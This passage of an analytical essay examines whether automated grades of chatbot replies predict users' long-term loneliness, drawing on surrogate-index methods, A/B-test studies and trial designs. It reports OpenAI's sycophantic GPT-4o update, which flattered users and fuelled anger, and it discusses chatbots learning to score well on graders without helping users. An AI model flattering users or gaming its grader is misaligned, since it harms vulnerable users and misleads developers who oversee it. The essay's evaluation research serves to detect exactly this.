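| Days a week with friends | +0.10 | −0.05 | −0.005 SD |
| Predicted effect after a year | | | −0.023 SD |

The prediction is right only if three assumptions hold. Assignment in the experiment must be as good as random, which a developer can ensure. The early measures must together capture the policy's whole effect, which is Prentice's condition applied to a group of measures. And the early measures must predict the outcome in the same way in both sets of data, which Athey and colleagues call *comparability*. They prove that no one can tell from the two sets of data alone whether these assumptions hold.

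They illustrate the danger with online advertising. People who click on an informative advertisement are more likely to buy the product, so clicks predict sales. A clickbait advertisement gets clicks from people with no interest in buying, so its clicks don't predict sales. Including the time people spend on the seller's website in the prediction would reduce the error. For a chatbot trained to pass a grader, the grade is like the clicks, and early measures of users' loneliness and contact with friends could serve the same purpose as time on the website.

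*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that the index can fail even when a policy affects the outcome only through the early measures, if something unobserved influences both those measures and the outcome. For example, depression may lead someone to use a chatbot more this month and to be lonelier next year. The index would then give minutes of use too much weight, and a policy that only shortened conversations would wrongly appear to prevent loneliness.

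The method has worked well in some settings. Athey and colleagues tested it on a Californian job-training programme with nine years of results. They set aside the long-term results from one site, Riverside, and built the index from three others. With six quarters of data, the estimate was close to the effect the full experiment had found, and the standard errors for employment were 35% smaller.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, tested a simple version of the surrogate index at Netflix. (An A/B test is a randomised comparison of versions of a product.) They used 14 days of data to predict the average effect over 63 days for 1,098 test arms. The prediction and the direct measurement led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. Of the changes predicted to be beneficial, 79% had a significant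 benefit over 63 days, and none was significantly harmful. Of all the changes that had a significant benefit, 65% had been predicted to be beneficial.

The 95% agreement is less impressive given that about 79% of the arms had no significant effect over 63 days, so always guessing "no effect" would have been right about 79% of the time. The 95% is also hard to reconcile with the paper's other numbers. If 21% of arms were significant on direct measurement and 13.5% on the index, the two results must have differed for at least 7.5% of arms, which would put agreement at 92.5% at most.

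More importantly, Netflix predicted a measure from earlier readings of the same measure, and the 63-day average included the first 14 days. A reply grade and loneliness a year later are far less alike. Sigerson and colleagues report broad agreement that it is often hard to find a better predictor than an early reading of the outcome itself. For a chatbot, this suggests asking users about loneliness after a month and using grades as a supplement at most.

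The Netflix paper doesn't name its outcome, but many platforms' long-term goal is retention, meaning that people keep coming back. Retention is a doubtful outcome to use for users attached to a chatbot, because their continued use may be the problem.

Meta has built something close to a validated reply score, though it predicts engagement rather than wellbeing. In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to predict whether a user would return within six hours of a conversation. They used it to score replies from candidate chatbots, converted the scores into predicted effects on a week's engagement, and compared these predictions with live experiments. In 113 comparisons from eight later experiments, the predictions never pointed clearly in the wrong direction, whereas the raw classifier scores did so 31 times. A developer could attempt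 the same with loneliness as the outcome, though this would require surveying users, while Meta needed only logs.

### What OpenAI's short tests missed

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

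The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra training signal. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy. Its automated tests generally looked good. A small A/B test, which tracked thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, suggested that users liked the new model. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' reaction and launched it.

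OpenAI finished rolling out the GPT-4o update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong and changed the model's instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company conceded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", as quoted in Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*.

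A longer A/B test with the same measures might not have helped. OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and then used the same kind of ratings to judge it, so the test was likely to miss problems that training on those ratings had caused. In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, users felt increasingly understood by the sycophantic chatbot over three weeks, so a longer test could have made the update look even better.

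The episode is a good argument for grading replies. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, and its review did not yet include its research on emotional reliance. An expert grade for either might have stopped the update, and OpenAI has since promised to let behaviour concerns block a launch even when A/B tests look good. But its account includes no measure of users' loneliness or wellbeing, so nobody can tell whether the update harmed them or whether restoring the old model helped. Running a six-month trial for every release is impractical, but one such trial can establish whether the quick grades used to vet releases are reliable.

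### Consent and the policy believed safer

The best-known precedent is an experiment that Facebook published in 2014 with researchers at Cornell University. The experiment covered 689,003 users for one week in January 2012. Facebook showed some of them fewer positive posts from their friends and others fewer negative posts. Those who saw fewer positive posts wrote slightly fewer positive words and slightly more negative ones. The largest effect was only about 0.02 SD, and the experiment measured the words people posted, which may not reflect how they felt.

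The users didn't know they were in a study. Facebook treated their acceptance of its data policy as consent. After a public outcry, the journal published an expression of concern about informed consent and users' inability to opt out. US rules on human-subjects research generally did not apply to private companies running experiments for their own purposes.

Companies can fairly defend ordinary product tests by saying that they change their products for everyone without asking, and that a trial exposes fewer people to a bad change. A trial of attached users is different because the developer would use private messages to pick out vulnerable people and then ask about their mental health. These users should know that they are in a study and be free to leave it. The developer needn't tell them which policy they have, but it should explain that the study compares ways of replying and follows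 their wellbeing.

Requiring consent can bias a trial, since people who agree may differ from those who refuse. In *The Rise of AI Companions*, 237 of 1,131 participants (21%) shared their chat histories. Asking separately for permission to grade transcripts would therefore be sensible, so that people who refuse can still answer the surveys. Anderson and colleagues want developers to offer an optional mode designed for long-term wellbeing. If many users requested it, the developer could randomly choose who got it immediately and who waited six months, so that both groups would consist of people who had asked for it.

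Withholding a policy from some users is harder to justify when clinicians believe it is safer. Both arms of the trial should get the best available protection against plainly unacceptable replies, such as those that mishandle a suicidal message. The trial should vary only what is uncertain, such as how warmly the chatbot responds to affection or how often it mentions other people. Experts' confidence isn't enough to answer such questions, as the trial of heart drugs showed.

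Switching someone to a new policy can itself cause distress. Harvard Gazette's *Chatbot attachment issues* (2026) describes De Freitas and colleagues' study of 54,861 Reddit posts from before and after two major updates. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% after Replika removed erotic role-play, and from 20% to 33% when GPT-5 arrived in ChatGPT. Reddit users aren't typical, but the risk is serious enough to affect the trial's design. If the trial starts when a new model is due anyway, users in both arms go through a change, so researchers won't mistake distress over the update for an effect of the policy.

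An independent board should see the results for each arm during the trial and have the power to stop it. The stopping rules need to be written beforehand, because repeated checking produces false positives. With five evenly spaced looks at the data, each tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is about 14%. The board can demand stronger evidence at early looks and may reasonably stop for signs of harm sooner than for signs of benefit. Anyone who reports thoughts of suicide in a survey needs help that day, whichever arm they are in.

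Even a well-run trial could miss rare but serious harms. If none of the 1,570 people in an arm suffered a particular harm, its true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 500. At that rate, about 2,300 of 1.2 million attached users would suffer it, so the developer would have to keep looking for cases after the launch.

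## Checking a grade against outcomes across many policy changes

A live trial of one response policy shows whether that policy helped users, but not whether grades will predict which policy is better next time, because it yields only one change in grades and one change in loneliness. Schultzberg, a researcher at Spotify, took up this problem in October 2026 by applying trial-level association, a concept from medical statistics, to AI products. He treats every product change as one trial and asks whether effects on an offline evaluation (a test run without live users) predict effects on users.

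### Four meanings of validity

Schultzberg distinguishes four claims that people make when they call an evaluation valid. The right-hand column applies them to an emotional-reliance grade.

| Level | Claim | Evidence for a reliance grade |
|---|---|---|
| Output | The grader agrees with people about single outputs | Clinicians pass the same replies as the automated grader |
| Cross-system | The grader ranks different models as people do | Higher-scoring models also win human comparisons |
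| Individual | Within one trial, the grade captures the change's whole effect on the outcome | Grades and later loneliness for the same users |
| Trial | Across many changes, effects on the grade predict effects on the outcome | Effects of many policies on both grades and loneliness |

Developers usually check validity at the output and cross-system levels, but a decision to launch a change without an experiment depends on validity at the trial level. Schultzberg constructs two artificial cases to prove that even individual-level validity is no substitute for trial-level validity.

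In one case, every change raises the grade by either 1 or 2 units, and within each trial the outcome depends only on the grade, so the capture condition holds perfectly. But better grades help people in a random half of the changes and harm them in the other half. The total effect on the outcome is always +1 or −1, however much the grade rises, so a developer who sees a rise of 2 units still faces a 50% chance of harm.

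In the other case, each change raises the grade and the outcome by the same amount, so the effect on the grade predicts the effect on the outcome perfectly. But each person's grade is measured with noise, so among people with the same grade, those who got the change still have better outcomes. The capture condition therefore fails in every trial.

Both cases are contrived, but they show that a developer could establish the capture condition in a large trial and still not know whether the next rise in grades will help anyone.

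### Correcting for noise

A developer never observes a change's true effects, only estimates from a finite number of graded replies and surveyed users. As with measures of individual users, random error in either estimate weakens the observed association. Schultzberg defines the reliability of a set of estimated effects as

reliability = variance of true effects / (variance of true effects + variance of random error)

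The observed R² is then roughly the true R² multiplied by both reliabilities. In his running example, a customer-support chatbot, effects on the grade have a true variance of 4 and an error variance of 1, which gives a reliability of 0.8. Effects on the outcome have a true variance of 0.09 and an equal error variance, so their reliability is 0.5. A true R² of 0.6 appears as

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24

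The squared correlation of 0.24 understates how closely the grade tracks the outcome, because independent errors inflate the two variances but don't change the covariance. The squared covariance in the example is 0.216. Dividing it by the observed variances gives 0.216 / (5 × 0.18) = 0.24, and subtracting the error variances first gives 0.216 / (4 × 0.09) = 0.6. Many people would discard the grade based on the uncorrected figure.

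The corrected figure is right on average but not very precise. In simulations with 200 past changes, a true R² of 0.5, and as much error as real variation in both the grade and the outcome, it was typically off by about 0.17.

A developer's records may also be a biased sample if it runs live experiments only on changes that have already scored well. The correction can then subtract more noise than the data contain, which makes the grade look more predictive than it is. In one of Schultzberg's examples, a true R² of 0.6 is estimated as 1. A developer that releases only models with good reliance scores would have to allow for this.

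### Launch, reject or test

Schultzberg turns the estimated relationship into a decision rule based on the risk that a change's true effect has the wrong sign. The developer launches a change without an experiment if the grade rises enough that the risk of harm or no benefit is at most, say, 10%. It rejects a change if the chance of any benefit is at most 10%, and tests the rest in live experiments.

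In the support example, the developer would launch changes that raise the grade by at least 2.94 percentage points and reject those that lower it by at least 3.02. The launch rule covers 14% of changes and the rejection rule covers 6%, so even with a fairly good grade, the other 80% still need an experiment. If the true R² were 0.3, the launch threshold would rise to 4.84 points and only about 3% of changes would meet it.

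The rule assumes that past and future changes come from the same population and that their effects follow a normal distribution. Schultzberg simulated what happens if one change in five belongs to a hidden group in which the grade predicts outcomes poorly. The estimated R² was nearly correct, yet 26% of launched changes failed to help, when the rule should have limited this to 10%. For chatbots, the hidden group might be policies that have learned to get high grades without improving users' wellbeing.

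The rule also treats a harm of 0.001 SD the same as a harm of 0.20 SD. For attached users, a developer should probably set a separate limit on the risk of harm above a stated size.

### A grader that errs differently on two policies

A grader can also make systematic errors. These do little harm to comparisons between policies if the grader makes them at the same rates on old and new replies. Suppose it passes 90% of good replies and fails 95% of bad ones. Every measured difference between policies is then 15% smaller than the true difference, but in the same direction.

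Now suppose the grader is slightly worse at recognising good replies in the new policy's style and passes 87% of them. Under the new policy, 65% of replies are good, a real improvement of 2 points.

| Component | Calculation | Effect on the observed difference |
|---|---|---|
| Real improvement, shrunk by grader error | 0.85 × 2.0 | +1.70 points |
| Good new replies that the grader wrongly fails | −3 × 0.65 | −1.95 points |
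| Observed difference | | −0.25 points |

The better policy gets a slightly lower grade, and grading a million more replies would only make the developer more confident in the wrong conclusion. The opposite error, in which the worse policy gets the higher grade, seems more likely when a developer trains a chatbot on the grader's criteria. Clinicians can detect either error by grading a sample of replies from both policies.

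A gap of 3 points in the grader's accuracy can't shift a comparison by more than 3 points, so it could account for the whole fall from 0.989 to 0.961 in the August 2026 card, but not for the 47-point rise that OpenAI reported in October 2025.

### Audit experiments

Once a developer launches high-scoring changes without experiments, it stops learning whether they improve users' wellbeing. It still tests middling changes, but those tests would miss the problem if grades had stopped predicting wellbeing only for high-scoring changes, because the chatbot had learned to score well without helping users.

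Schultzberg's remedy is the *audit experiment*, in which the developer runs a live experiment on a random fraction of the changes it would have launched on grades alone. Random selection matters because a developer that audits only the changes it already doubts will learn little about the rest.

In a simulation, a company considered 150 changes in each period. At some point, large gains in the grade began to bring worse outcomes. Without audits, the company kept launching about 19 changes a period, 31% of which failed to help. A statistical check on the changes it still tested detected the problem in only 1.7% of runs. When the company audited 40% of its launches, it detected the problem in 96% of runs, usually within three or four periods.

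Chatbot developers launch fewer than 19 reliance policies a period. If a developer launched three a year, auditing 40% of them would produce about one experiment a year, and each would need months to show an effect on loneliness. Keeping a long-term holdout for every major policy change would be more sensible until there are enough results to justify skipping some.

### Headlines and assistants

Schultzberg tried the method on public data from Upworthy, a website that randomly showed its readers different headlines for the same article. He kept 183 comparisons. A language model graded how clearly each headline conveyed what the reader would get, and the outcome was the share of readers who clicked.

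The estimates were precise, with reliabilities of 0.93 for the grades and 0.74 for the clicks, but the corrected R² was only 0.023. Launching a headline on its grade alone would have required the grade to rise by 134 points on a 100-point scale. The rule therefore sent all 183 headlines to an experiment, as it should when the grade is uninformative.

This test only distantly resembles grading chatbot replies. Loneliness changes over months rather than in the second it takes to click, and a headline is a single line outside any conversation. The headlines were also graded for clarity, but readers click out of curiosity, so a headline that gives away the point may well get fewer clicks. Schultzberg chose this mismatch to separate precise measurement from useful prediction, so the result shouldn't count as evidence that reply grades fail.

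Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, used language models in place of human readers on the same archive. The models' raw answers recovered only 39% of the effect on people. Calibrating the answers against human data closed the gap, but Persson and colleagues stress that the predicted effect of a new change generally cannot be verified without human outcomes.

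Meta's conversational assistant is a closer case, although the outcome measured was engagement rather than wellbeing. Li and colleagues compiled 489 comparisons from 27 experiments. In 22 of the 90 comparisons in one batch, the candidate and the existing assistant differed in general capability, and the raw reply score pointed in the wrong direction every time. Correcting for the difference in capability fixed all 22 errors. In a later batch, the raw score had no such errors in the 78 comparisons between equally capable models.

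The score was therefore usable for one kind of change but pointed in the wrong direction for another. Pooling different kinds of change can also make a grade and an outcome look related when they are unrelated within each kind. Schultzberg constructs two groups of changes, each with an R² of zero. One group has higher average effects on both the grade and the outcome, so pooling the two gives an R² of 0.81. He advises developers to define the groups before looking at the data. A developer checking a reliance grade would be unwise to pool a reworded reply to affectionate messages with the launch of a new model.

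### The comparisons that chatbot trials supply

The table counts comparisons between chatbot versions in the randomised trials found so far that measured loneliness or something close to it. A trial with five versions gives four comparisons, because one version serves as the reference.

| Trial | Comparisons | Closest outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | 4 of relationship-seeking, 1 of memory | Loneliness and social connectedness after four weeks |
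| Fang and colleagues | 2 of text and voice | Loneliness after four weeks |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 2 of sycophancy | Satisfaction with social life over three weeks |
| De Freitas and colleagues | 2 of emotional and practical replies | Loneliness after 15 minutes |
| Luettgau and colleagues | 1 of personal information | Wellbeing after two to three weeks |
| Kuta and colleagues | 1 of a therapy chatbot with ChatGPT | Depression and wellbeing |

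Only seven of the 13 comparisons, from two trials, have loneliness scores after several weeks. Trials that varied whether people used a chatbot are not counted. Guingrich and Graziano, for instance, compared Replika with word games, which have no replies to grade.

Seven points are too few to estimate R². If grades and loneliness were unrelated, seven independent points would still give an R² above 0.57 about one time in 20. These seven aren't independent, since several share a reference group. They also mix changes to warmth, memory and voice, which may affect people in different ways.

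The effects are also too small for the trials to measure precisely. In the British trial by Kirk and colleagues, the margin of error implies a standard error of roughly 0.04 SD when comparing two steering levels on social health. If the true effects of such versions have a spread of 0.03 SD, the reliability of the measured effects is about 0.3. A true R² of 0.6 would then appear as less than 0.2, even if the grades were measured perfectly.

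The most basic obstacle is that nobody has graded the replies in these trials by a common set of criteria. Doing so would take fairly little work.

### Regrading old transcripts

Researchers who kept their transcripts could score them with today's graders. Fang and colleagues' trial alone produced more than 300,000 messages and already has loneliness scores for its participants. The researchers would need to check that participants' consent covers the new use, and to remove identifying details before giving any text to a developer's grader.

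The graders should not know which version of the chatbot wrote a reply or how the user fared. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value*, measured how knowing outcomes affects a language model that grades the work of coding agents. When they told the grader the result of a preliminary check, its apparent accuracy, measured against a stricter hidden check, rose by 0.103 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Chatbot transcripts can also reveal outcomes, as when a user mentions a weekend with friends, so graders should see the conversation only up to the reply they are judging.

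Grading the same conversations that led to the outcomes can also make grades look more predictive than they are. If one group happens to include more people in distress, its replies may get lower grades and its members may end up lonelier, whatever the policy did. In Schultzberg's simulation, a correlation of 0.3 between the errors in the two measures made a true R² of 0.6 look like 0.86. One remedy is to split each group at random, grade the replies to one half and measure loneliness in the other. Another is to run the archived chatbots on a fixed set of messages. Kirk and colleagues did this with 100 prompts to score their versions for relationship-seeking, and they could apply a reliance grader in the same way.

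The analysis should also check whether the grade adds anything to information that is easier to collect. Yan and colleagues found that four smaller graders added nothing detectable beyond whether the agent's work ran and what it had cost. The largest grader did add information, but simple counts of the agent's actions could replace most of it. For a chatbot, the grade should be compared with minutes of use and an early loneliness score.

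Regrading could set limits on how much wellbeing improves with a higher grade, though it won't yield a trustworthy R². Suppose graders passed 90% of the reserved versions' replies in the British trial and 60% of the relationship-seeking versions'. The trial ruled out an advantage of more than 0.02 SD in social health for the reserved versions. A 30-point lead in pass rate would therefore have improved social health by at most 0.02 SD over four weeks, at least for ordinary British adults. Few of them were attached to a chatbot, so the limit might not apply to the users OpenAI flags.

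### One trial with many policies

A developer could make many comparisons at once by randomly assigning attached users to, say, 20 response policies with a wide range of grades. The British trial, which used five steering levels, is a small precedent. Attachment in that trial peaked at a moderately relationship-seeking version, which a comparison of the two extremes would have missed, so intermediate levels are needed.

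Raising the grade in only one way would be a mistake. If all 20 policies differed only in how often the chatbot mentions friends, the trial would reveal the effect of mentioning friends and nothing about the grade in general. A better design would raise the grade by four routes, with five levels of each:

- mentioning other people more often
- claiming fewer feelings of its own
- asking more about the user's life away from the chatbot
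- adding a stock sentence that satisfies the grader and changes nothing else

The stock sentence is included to test whether replies can game the grade. If users who get it do as well as users whose replies earned the same grade in other ways, the grader's criteria may be harder to game than critics fear. If they do worse, the difference measures how much gaming the grade would harm users. Clinicians would have to consider all the low-graded replies safe, even if inferior.

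The required sample depends on how much the policies' effects differ. Suppose their true effects on loneliness have a spread of 0.05 SD, the developer wants a reliability of 0.8, and starting and final loneliness correlate at 0.70. Each policy then needs about 820 completed surveys, or 16,300 in all. If one in 20 people agrees to take part and 37% of those finish, as assumed for the single live trial, the developer would have to invite about 880,000 people. That is nearly three quarters of the 1.2 million users who show possible signs of attachment in a week, so better payment and more reminders would help a lot. With a spread of only 0.02 SD, the trial would need about 100,000 completed surveys and would probably be infeasible.

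Even with 20 policies, the estimate of R² would be imprecise. If the true value were 0.6 and the developer measured every effect without error, the 95% interval would typically run from about 0.26 to 0.82. The slope is easier to estimate precisely. If the grades range from 50% to 100% and turn out to be unrelated to the effects, the trial could typically rule out a benefit of more than about 0.07 SD from a 47-point rise like OpenAI's.

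### What would settle the question

The developer should publish its criteria for judging the results before anyone sees them. Otherwise, someone will call the results encouraging whatever pattern they show. The following criteria would be reasonable.

| Verdict | Results that would justify it | Use of the grade |
|---|---|---|
| Validated | Higher grades go with less loneliness and no loss of human contact, by every route. Predictions hold for policies left out of the analysis and for the next model | Choose between similar policies on grades, with random audits |
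| Limited | The link holds only for some users, some routes or part of the range of grades | Use the grade only there, and run trials elsewhere |
| Refuted | The slope is flat, with an interval that excludes any worthwhile benefit, or higher grades go with more loneliness | Keep the grade for catching unacceptable replies, and stop citing it as progress on wellbeing |
| Undecided | The interval includes both a worthwhile benefit and none | Make no claim about wellbeing |

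If the policies differ enough for a trial to detect a difference in outcomes, the trial would probably show that the grade predicts outcomes only under some conditions. Meta's score already predicts engagement only under some conditions, and it is easy to see where a reliance grade could fail. For example, it might predict outcomes well between 50% and 90% but not above 90%, because the remaining failures are too rare to affect anyone's loneliness.

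Fully validating a grade would take years. To establish that at most 10% of policies launched on their grades fail to help, a developer would need about 29 audited launches in a row without a failure, even if it could determine the direction of every effect. A single trial of many policies could refute the grade much sooner, if the slope of outcomes against grades were flat.

The trial might also find that the policies' true effects barely differ. R² would then mean very little, because there would be almost no difference to predict. Attached users would be about equally lonely under every policy, and a developer hoping to help them would have to change something other than the wording of replies.
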